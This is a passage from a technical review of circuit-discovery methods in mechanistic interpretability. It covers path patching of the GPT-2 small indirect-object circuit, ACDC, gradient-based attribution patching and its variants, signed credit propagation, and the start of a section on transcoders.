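Each $s$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of the subject, because taking the heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings barely changed the logit difference (from 3.56 to 3.57).

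The S-inhibition heads carry information about where the first "John" was, but they attend to the second, so an earlier head must have written the position there. Wang and colleagues used the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver and found four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and the researchers called them duplicate token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token just after the first "John", as induction heads usually do. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time. In this circuit, their output mainly indicates where the first "John" was.

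Another patching experiment supported this account. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs on sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using sentences that changed the repeated name but kept its positions had less than 8% of that effect, so the token signal probably comes from somewhere else.

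The duplicate token heads also influence the S-inhibition heads' keys, but their effect on the logit difference through the keys has the opposite sign. Ablating either head would measure only the net effect of both routes. Three other heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, help through the keys. Their attention patterns are less clear, so Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" duplicate token and induction heads.

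The last step used the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John" as the receiver and identified two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. So the longest chain in the circuit runs from a previous-token head through an induction head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover to the logits.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of removing whole groups of heads from the circuit. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's mean output. The complete circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10.

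| Group | Heads | Receiver used to find them | Logit difference without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name movers' queries | 0.24 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S-inhibition heads' values and keys | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S-inhibition heads' values and keys | 0.97 |
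| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads' keys | 1.31 |

Eight backup name movers bring the circuit to 26 heads, half of which influence the answer mainly through other heads. Removing the S-inhibition heads does far more damage than removing the name movers that write the answer, partly because the backup heads can replace the name movers but also depend on information about which name to copy.

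### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, and its heads have become a standard reference. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses these heads to study the 640 of 60,000 prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. But the original experiments show that the circuit is incomplete.

Wang and colleagues removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should have similar effects if the circuit contains everything the model uses. The results were close for random sets and for whole groups of heads. A greedy search found other sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what was missing from the circuit.

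They also did not trace the role of the MLP blocks. Removing the first block reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other single block has little effect, but removing all of them after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The attention heads therefore cannot carry out the task without MLP blocks that the circuit does not cover.

The circuit nevertheless led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

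### Testing a set of paths at once

Patching one route at a time can miss interactions between routes. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the method to test a complete explanation. A hypothesis is a set of paths from the input to the output that are thought to be important. To test it, researchers feed the original prompt to these paths and the counterfactual to all others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

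This requires separating paths that share components. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. The method gives every appearance its own label:

$$G_T(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = f_1\big(f_0(x_1) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_3) + x_4$$

When all four inputs are the same, the result is the same as the original network's. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, we set $x_1$ to the counterfactual input and the other three to the original input. This doesn't affect the copy of $f_0$ that writes directly to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this copying operation "Treeify" because it turns a graph with shared parts into a tree.

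The same idea solves the self-repair problem in the toy model. In the expanded version, one copy of A writes to the logit, a second feeds the B that writes to the logit, and a third feeds the B that C reads. If we remove the first two copies and leave the third, C behaves as it did in the intact run. The logit falls to 0, which gives A's full effect of 3.2. Removing all three copies gives 1.4.

To score a hypothesis, the researchers compare its error with the error from treating every path as unimportant:

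$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(x_r),\, G(x_c))\big]}$$

Here $x_r$ is the original prompt, $x_c$ the counterfactual, $G_H$ the model with the unimportant paths patched, and $\delta$ a measure of how much two outputs differ. A hypothesis that includes every path scores 100%, and a bad one can score below zero.

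A high score means that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested prompts, but other paths may also be involved. For example, if an output is determined by a majority vote of several identical components, any set that contains a majority will explain it perfectly, even though the others also contribute.

### How much of induction the standard account explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this score to induction heads, which help predict that [B] will follow the second [A] in the sequence "[A] [B] … [A]". In the simplest account, from Elhage and colleagues, a previous-token head marks [B] as following [A]. At the second [A], the induction head uses that mark to attend to [B] and copies it.

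The test ran a model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks on 100,000 passages of web text. The researchers had inspected attention patterns and identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They measured changes in the model's loss on the actual next token. A score of 0% corresponded to treating every path through the two induction heads as unimportant and all other paths as important.

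The researchers tested the simple account separately for each input to the induction heads. Under this account, the values depend only on the token [B], the queries only on the second [A], and the keys only on the output of the previous-token head. Restricting one input while leaving the other two intact gave scores of 64.1% for the values, 48.7% for the queries and 53.3% for the keys. Restricting all three at once lowered the score to 28.2%.

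The first omission was the indirect routes through the other first-layer heads. Several of these heads partly attend to the token at their own position, so their output contains a transformed copy of that token. The induction heads evidently use these copies as well as the token itself. Adding the routes raised the score to 86.2% for the values and 72.6% for the queries. A corresponding change to the keys, which also excluded tokens before [A], gave only 55.8%. The combined score was 48.6%.

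The keys improved little because the model matches more than one preceding token. Letting the queries and keys use a three-token window raised the combined score to 55.2%. To find what was missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens whose loss changed under the hypothesis. One of the induction heads also seemed to copy words that are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them. The unexplained error was 24% of the baseline on text where induction helps, but 54% on text where copying any earlier token helps. Adding the paths for this second behaviour raised the score to 73.5%.

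The simple account correctly identifies the main heads, but it explains just over a quarter of what the induction heads do in this model. Much of the rest comes from indirect routes that a diagram of two connected heads leaves out.

### How the set-up affects the result

The counterfactual prompt determines which information a patch removes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model usually completes with another number. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 reduced the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5%. Giving the head a different number instead left it at 88.0%. They suspect that this head helps detect that the preceding token is a number, whatever its value. A counterfactual that always contains a number excludes such heads. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between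 numbers, but not how it recognises them.

Averaging a metric over all prompts before comparing runs can hide effects, because an increase on some prompts can cancel a decrease on others. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference this way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend metrics without this problem, such as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's whole probability distribution changes. But cancellation can occasionally help. In a test of whether a model knows which of two animals is bigger, including the same questions with "smaller" would cancel out any general preference for common animal names.

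Researchers also have to decide whether to recompute or freeze MLP blocks in step 2. If the blocks recompute, as in the indirect-object study, routes through an MLP count as direct and the MLP never appears in the chain. Freezing the blocks excludes such routes, so researchers must test the MLPs separately as senders and receivers. This matters for tasks that rely on MLPs, such as completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, where earlier work attributed the comparison of years to MLP blocks in late layers.

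### Automating the search

Testing a route takes four forward passes, but two of them store activations that can be reused for every route, so each additional route takes only two more. *Query Circuits* (2025) also gives two passes as the figure for testing a single edge (a connection from one component to another). GPT-2 small has almost 33,000 edges when queries, keys and values are counted separately, so testing them all on one pair of prompts would take about 66,000 passes.

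Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backward through earlier components, testing each edge into a component. For each test, ACDC replaces the activation along the edge with its counterfactual value and measures the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. If the divergence increases by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

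ACDC leaves removed edges at their counterfactual values, so it tests each new edge in a partly altered model. If two routes are redundant, so that either is enough on its own, removing the first changes little, but the second then becomes essential. ACDC would keep only one of them, and which one would depend on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues report one task where the order did change their results.

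On the year-completion task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, a run that treated each head as one unit took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and returned nine heads, all from the known circuit. A lower threshold recovered more of the circuit, but also returned many heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

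ACDC was especially poor at finding the negative name movers. It never found them when its metric was the logit difference, because removing these heads increases the logit difference, which the algorithm counts as an improvement. KL divergence can detect them, because removing them changes the model's predictions, but ACDC recovered them only at very low thresholds.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ACDC's rule as keeping any edge whose removal causes a large change in either direction. Conmy and colleagues tried a similar rule with the logit difference, and it recovered the indirect-object circuit less well than either of the other two options.

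A comparison of ACDC's settings scored how well it separated edges in the known circuits from all others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the task of identifying indirect objects, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On a task about Python documentation, it scored above 0.97 with either KL divergence or the task's own metric. These scores depend on the reference circuits, which researchers assembled by hand and may be wrong about some edges.

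Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, automated the original procedure more directly. Their program patches all earlier heads into a receiver, keeps those whose effects stand out from the average, and uses them as the next receivers. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, it found 21 heads, including 14 of the 15 they had found by patching manually. But the result depended heavily on the thresholds. Across the settings they tried, the circuit had between 13 and 115 heads and reproduced between 27% and 113% of the original logit difference.

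They also tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, where a full search takes a lot of computation. They cut this computation by 60% to 93% by first discarding heads that seemed unimportant according to their weights and activations. But on indirect objects, the final circuits for four models contained, on average, only 66% of the heads from the full search.

Andersen and colleagues could have missed indirect contributors if they had looked only for heads that behave differently on the two prompts. A previous-token head, for example, has the same attention pattern on both, even when the task depends on it. They therefore also used a criterion that relies on the original prompts alone.

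*Query Circuits* reports that even on GPT-2 Large, ACDC took about five hours on an A100 to explain one prompt, while gradient-based approximations took less than ten seconds.

### Patching one complete path

Replacing what one component sends to another affects every path that uses that edge, because the change in the receiver's output spreads to everything that reads it. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) introduces Isolating Path Effects, a method that follows a single path from the input to the logits.

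For a path through components $a$, $b$ and $c$, the method first computes the change in what $a$ writes when it receives the counterfactual input. It then passes only that change to $b$, with all of $b$'s other inputs at their original values:

$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

Here $x_b$ is $b$'s original input, $f_b$ is the function that $b$ computes, and $\Delta m_a$ is the change in $a$'s output. The method repeats this calculation for $c$, using $\Delta m_b$, and adds the final change to the residual stream just before the logits. This is equivalent to changing a single copy of the input in the expanded graph of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

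In the toy model, removing A's contribution along the path through B to the logit lowers the logit by 3.0. Removing its contribution along the path through B and then C raises the logit by 1.8, and removing its direct contribution lowers it by 0.2. Together, these changes lower the logit by 1.4, which is A's total effect. Patching the edge from A to B combines the first two changes and lowers the logit by 1.2. The path effects add up exactly here because no two paths from A meet in the same nonlinear component. In a real model they often do, and the effects then need not add up to the total.

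The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so Brunello and colleagues also search backward from the logits. They score each partial path and extend it only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. The assumption could fail when two routes into a component cancel, because the partial path might then score low even if both extensions score high.

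On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. On a public benchmark for the same task, it matched ordinary edge patching, with a distance of 0.02 between the circuit's performance and the model's. It did much worse on the larger Qwen-2.5, where the distance was 0.57, compared with 0.49 for edge patching and 0.72 for a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few paths in the deeper model. The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so they had to sum the scores of all paths through each edge. It therefore did not test whether the method found the right complete paths.

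Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, take a different approach to separating paths that meet in an MLP. An MLP's response to the sum of two inputs generally differs from the sum of its responses to each. They put the difference into a separate compensation term:

$$\text{mlp}(\text{attn}(x) + x) = \text{mlp}(\text{attn}(x)) + \text{mlp}(x) + \text{Cps}(x)$$

The equation is exact only because $\text{Cps}$ is defined as whatever the other two terms leave out. If the inputs interact strongly, $\text{Cps}$ will contain much of the MLP's output, and the separate paths will explain less of it.

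Chen and colleagues used this decomposition in GPT-2 small to find paths for three skills: using the previous token, induction, and following a pattern set by examples in the prompt. They ran ACDC on many small batches of text and on altered versions without the skill. They counted a path as part of the skill if it appeared often for the original text but not for the altered versions. Of the edges in the induction paths, 74% also belonged to the previous-token paths, compared with 19% in the circuits that ACDC produced on its own. The higher overlap fits the idea that induction builds on the previous-token skill.

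The model gave its original answer at most 8% of the time when the paths for a skill were removed. It did so 18% to 30% of the time when 500 random paths were removed, which is about the number in a typical skill. The chosen paths clearly matter more than random ones, but removing the paths for any one skill also disrupted the other two almost completely, possibly because the skills share earlier steps. The experiment therefore cannot show which paths are specific to a single skill.

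## Screening many components with gradients and backward decomposition

Patching requires a separate run for every component or route, which becomes impractical in large models. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Patching its 307,200 MLP neurons the same way would take about 31 million passes. Gradients can estimate all these effects at once, often well enough to show which components are worth patching.

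### One backward pass for every component

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating each patch as a small change to a model that is roughly linear nearby. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the counterfactual. If the prompt stays fixed and the model recomputes everything after the component, the metric $M$ depends only on $a$. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

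$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four forward passes. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, patching takes about 30,000 times as much compute as this method.

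The gradient covers indirect effects as well as direct ones. Suppose $M$ is the logit of token $t$, the normalisation is fixed, and $R(a)$ is again everything the model computes after the component. Then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(u_t + J^\top u_t\right), \qquad J = \frac{\partial R}{\partial a}$$

The first term gives the direct effect and the second estimates the indirect effect. A component that writes nothing along $u_t$ can therefore still have a high score.

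The same approach works for edges, the connections between components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses it to score every edge and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). The score for an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is the change in $u$'s output multiplied by the gradient at $v$'s input. It estimates the effect that path patching would measure for that edge, and three passes are enough to score every edge in the model.

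Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for head outputs, for queries, keys and values, and for most layer outputs, but poorly for the whole residual stream, where a patch is too large a change for the normalisation to behave linearly. The estimates also failed for the first MLP block, which seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. There are no meaningful values halfway between two tokens, so a linear estimate is unreliable there.

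Backup heads' responses mostly cancel over a full patch, but the slope at the starting point can still be large. The resulting error in attribution patching is more useful here, because it may flag a redundant head that ordinary patching would miss.

### Saturation and averaged gradients

A gradient describes the model only near one point. If a later component has reached its maximum output, a small change in its input has no effect, even though a large change would have one.

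Suppose that component B in the toy model adds three times A's signal to the logit, up to a maximum of 3.0. A's signal is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. As before, A also adds 0.2 directly to the logit on the original prompt and nothing on the counterfactual.

| Method | Slope of B | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching | – | 3.0 | 3.2 |
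| Gradient on the original prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gradient on the counterfactual | 3 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Average over 5 points | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Average over 25 points | 1.44 | 2.88 | 3.08 |

On the original prompt, the gradient recovers only A's direct effect, so A looks as unimportant as it does under direct logit attribution. The gradient on the counterfactual makes A look too important, because it doesn't account for B reaching its maximum.

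Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this error by averaging gradients between the two prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores an edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the two prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the prompts' token embeddings, $x_v$ is $v$'s input, and $L$ is a loss, such as the negative of the metric. The model runs on embeddings at points along the line between $e$ and $e'$. The averages in the table assume that A's signal changes evenly along this line. In a real network the signal may change unevenly, so even many steps may not give the exact effect of a patch.

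Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though circuits based on real patching were sometimes better. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the metric. EAP takes the gradient only at the unpatched model, where the divergence from the unpatched output is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

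Attention weights can saturate as well. If a head already gives one token nearly all its attention, a small change to a key barely alters the pattern, but replacing the key may redirect the head completely. *AtP* (2024) handles this by recomputing the softmax exactly when it patches a query or key, and using the gradient only for later steps. It also randomly drops parts of the gradient during the backward pass, because a component's positive and negative effects can nearly cancel and make its score misleadingly small.

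### Replacing the gradient with relevance

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer, using rules that aim to keep the total constant from one layer to the next.

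The method treats some parts of the calculation, such as the normalisation scale, as constants during the backward pass. For an activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. Where the network multiplies two signals, the method gives each half the credit, because giving both full credit would count the product twice.

The ratio rule gives the correct indirect effect in the example above. B's output is 3.0 and its input is 2, so the coefficient is 1.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives 3.0. But this works only because the counterfactual signal is zero. If the signal were 1, B would still add 3.0, so the true indirect effect would be zero, but the rule would give 1.5.

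Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by real patching rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Both methods use two forward passes and one backward pass.

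The usual rule for attention can miss indirect contributions because it holds the attention weights constant, which removes the query and key routes from the backward pass. For example, the S-inhibition heads would receive no credit for changing where the name movers attend.

### Effects that cancel across positions

Researchers often add up a component's scores over all token positions, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another sums to zero, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

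They measured both problems on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Summing over positions before taking absolute values changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when they applied one method to different subsets of the data. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports less cancellation overall. In five models processing text with a repeated prefix, summing EAP-IG scores over positions cancelled 7% to 13% of their total absolute size. This is an average over all edges, so the scores for a few edges can still cancel almost completely.

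The method that Haklay and colleagues propose, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections that attention makes between positions. To score a key at an earlier token, for example, it replaces only that key, recomputes the attention pattern and the head's output $z^*$, and calculates

$$(z^* - z) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial z}$$

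where $z$ is the head's original output. Queries and values work the same way. The exact calculation inside the head avoids errors from saturated attention, but later components can still saturate.

Prompts of different lengths don't have matching positions. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject of a sentence, so that "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. A language model can produce the labels. The method still adds up scores within a span, so positive and negative scores can cancel. On the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, its circuits were about as faithful as those from ordinary EAP but had far fewer edges.

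### Sending the target backward without a second prompt

All the methods so far depend on a counterfactual prompt, and changing that prompt can change the resulting circuit. Several newer methods use only the original prompt and divide the output among the components that produced it, without estimating what a particular replacement would change.

An early example is information flow routes, which traces the size of each component's contribution backward through the residual stream. Its scores have no sign, so a head that suppresses an answer looks the same as one that promotes it. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) points out that the method also follows only the value route through attention. It therefore misses components that act by changing where a later head attends.

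Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, include the query and key routes. Their method starts with the target token's row of the unembedding matrix, the direction that raises its logit. It then updates this direction, $t$, one layer at a time, moving toward the input:

$$t_{\text{mid}} = t_{l+1} + g_{\text{MLP}}(t_{l+1}), \qquad t_l = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{attn}}(t_{\text{mid}})$$

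Each $g$ uses a linear approximation of a block on this prompt to map a direction in the block's output to the corresponding direction in its input. A component's score is the dot product of its output with $t$ at the point where that output enters the residual stream. Without the $g$ terms, $t$ would never change and the score would be the direct effect. The $g$ terms add the indirect effects through later layers.

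For an attention head, $g$ combines three routes:

$$g_{\text{head}}(t) = \mu_Q\, g_Q(t) + \mu_K\, g_K(t) + \mu_V\, g_V(t), \qquad \mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1$$

The value route treats the attention pattern as fixed. The query and key routes give credit to whatever made the head attend to a token, if attending to that token raises the target more than the head's average does. By default, the value route gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. In the MLP blocks of recent models, one signal multiplies another as a gate, and the method divides credit equally between the two. Because the weights divide the credit, a component's score can be smaller than the effect of removing it.

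Jantsch and colleagues ranked the attention heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured the answer's probability as they removed or restored the highest-ranked ones. The scores below are the area under the restoration curve minus the area under the removal curve. They can exceed 100 because a partly restored model sometimes gives the answer a higher probability than the full model does.

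| Ranking | Factual statements | Indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attention heads by activation size | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Information flow routes | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

Ranking heads by the size of their activations gave the best result for indirect objects, so a high score on this task is weak evidence that a method has found the right mechanism. Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with real patching for all 1,024 heads on this task. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation across all heads was lower, at 0.39, mostly because about 900 heads have almost no effect and their order is close to arbitrary.

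The method tracks the logit of a single token, so it misses components that help by lowering the logits of competing tokens. It also ignores interactions between components that change together.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) replaces the counterfactual with paraphrases of the same prompt. The method averages gradients with respect to the model's weights over the paraphrases, which reduces the influence of wording. It then finds the main directions that these gradients share within each attention or MLP block, and gives high scores to heads that account for much of those directions. For the task of identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit.

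### Following signed credit through each route

UNPACK, a method by Chen, van Stein and Plaat, starts with each component's direct contribution to the target logit and repeatedly passes that credit back to earlier components.

For an attention head, UNPACK first divides the credit among the tokens the head attends to, then divides each token's share among the earlier components that helped produce the attention score. For an MLP block, it divides the credit among neurons, then among the components that activated them. It repeats this in earlier layers until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. Components that oppose the result receive negative credit.

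Signed credit can become unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9 to a total of 1, their proportional shares are 1,000% and −900%. UNPACK limits how small the divisor can become, but this means it doesn't conserve credit exactly.

Of six versions tested on 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, the best followed the query, key and value routes and gave the correct name the most credit of any token on 97% of prompts. The best version that followed only the key route did so on 21%.

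A method that only recognised copying would also credit the name that the model copies, so that result doesn't show that UNPACK found the circuit. The researchers therefore traced the logit of the wrong name, which occurs twice ("John" in the earlier example). Its first occurrence received 22.2% of the credit and its second only 7.3%. In prompts without a repeated name, a name at the later position received 23.9% of the credit for its own logit. The method had evidently detected suppression that depends on the repetition. The first occurrence also received more credit than the second in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

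UNPACK can start from a component instead of a logit. The researchers used this to test three connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. The test covered only heads after the first layer.

| Receiver | Route | Expected senders | Median rank | Found among the top 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition heads | Value | Duplicate token heads | 1 | 95% |
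| S-inhibition heads | Value | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction heads | Key | Previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |

These ranks cover only the route that Wang and colleagues had identified. With all routes combined, the expected senders had median ranks between 2 and 4. The agreement is still good, but excluding the first layer also removed two of the three duplicate token heads. Chen and colleagues warn that early heads and MLP blocks can accumulate high scores just because many paths pass through them, which makes an unfamiliar circuit harder to interpret. They tested the method only on indirect objects.

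### Separating direct from indirect effects in a gradient

An ordinary gradient combines the effects of every path from a component to the output. To isolate the direct effect, researchers can apply a stop-gradient to the output of every intermediate component, which leaves that output unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The gradient can then reach the original component only along the residual stream.

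In the toy model, suppose A's signal is 0.5, so B adds 1.5 to the logit and is not saturated. With a counterfactual of zero, the full gradient gives A a total effect of 1.7. Stopping the gradient at B leaves a direct effect of 0.2, so the indirect effect is 1.5. If B were saturated, both calculations would give 0.2, and the estimated indirect effect would again be zero.

We can measure how one component directly affects another by taking the gradient of the second component's activation, rather than of the logit, and stopping the gradient at everything between the two components. Attribution graphs use the same method for features.

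Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply it to pieces of a model's weights. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Training favours sets of subcomponents in which only a few are needed for any given token. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged, so training searches for the combinations whose removal changes it most. The method also learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, $g_c$, which is near zero where the model does not need that subcomponent.

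A subcomponent's activation is $a_c = V_c^\top x$, where $x$ is the input to the matrix. The direct attribution from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ is

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'}$$

The star means the gradient stops at every subcomponent except the source. The formula has no counterfactual because it measures the source's activation relative to zero.

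Bushnaq and colleagues used these attributions to study a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. After "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The attributions suggested that attention in the second layer brings information about the opening bracket to the last token, where it helps form a third-layer query for an opening bracket. Removing the relevant second-layer attention outputs from the original model reduced the probability to 0.015.

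Removing the same attention outputs from a stripped-down model, which kept only the subcomponents in the researchers' graph, had a very different effect: the probability stayed near 1. Testing a proposed contributor in the full model is therefore safer than testing it in a reduced version that merely gives the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that their gradients describe local behaviour and can be misleading when attention is saturated.

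### From screening to patching

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and then checking the leading candidates with real patches. In a search of this kind, false negatives are worse than false positives, because patching will expose an unimportant candidate but never tests a component that the screen has discarded. A practical search for indirect contributors could go as follows:

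1. Choose a metric and one or more counterfactual prompts, and compute gradient scores for every component at every position. Average the gradients over several points between the prompts, and recompute the softmax when scoring queries and keys.
2. Compute the direct scores with stop-gradients, using the same prompts and metric. Subtract them from the full scores and rank components by the absolute difference, without first adding up positions.
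3. Patch the leading candidates one at a time in the original model to measure their total effects. For GPT-2 XL, testing the top 200 of the 120,000 combinations of head and position takes 200 patched runs per pair of prompts.
4. Use path patching on the confirmed candidates to find which later components carry their effects.
5. Patch random subsets of the components that the screen rejected. *AtP* uses this check to put a statistical limit on the size of any effects the screen missed. If a subset changes the metric substantially, divide it into smaller groups and patch those to find the components responsible.

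## Transcoders: making effects between MLP features traceable

Path patching and gradient scores can show that an effect passes through an MLP block, but not what the block computes. To trace the effect through the block, researchers need units smaller than the block and connections between those units that stay the same from prompt to prompt. Transcoders provide both by replacing the block with an approximation.

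### Why MLP blocks are hard to trace through

Neurons are a smaller unit, but most of them respond to many unrelated concepts, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons. Tracing a chain of effects through such a neuron doesn't show which of its concepts mattered.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer better units. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and many match a concept that a person can name. With one SAE before an MLP block and another after it, researchers can ask how an earlier feature affects a later one. If $z$ is the earlier feature's activation, $z'$ the later one's and $y$ the output of the block, the gradient estimate of the effect is

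$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on the rest of the input. For example, a neuron with a ReLU activation function outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A feature that adds 1 to the neuron's input raises its output by 1 if the other inputs sum to 2, but has no effect if they sum to −5. An SAE feature usually involves many neurons, so its effect on another feature can differ on every prompt.

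*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose patching shows that this feature activates some later feature on one prompt. That measurement can't show whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames would still activate it on other prompts.

### How a transcoder works

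An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input $x$:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input. It also has a decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which the transcoder multiplies by the feature's activation and adds to the output. There are usually far more features than dimensions in the residual stream. Training minimises

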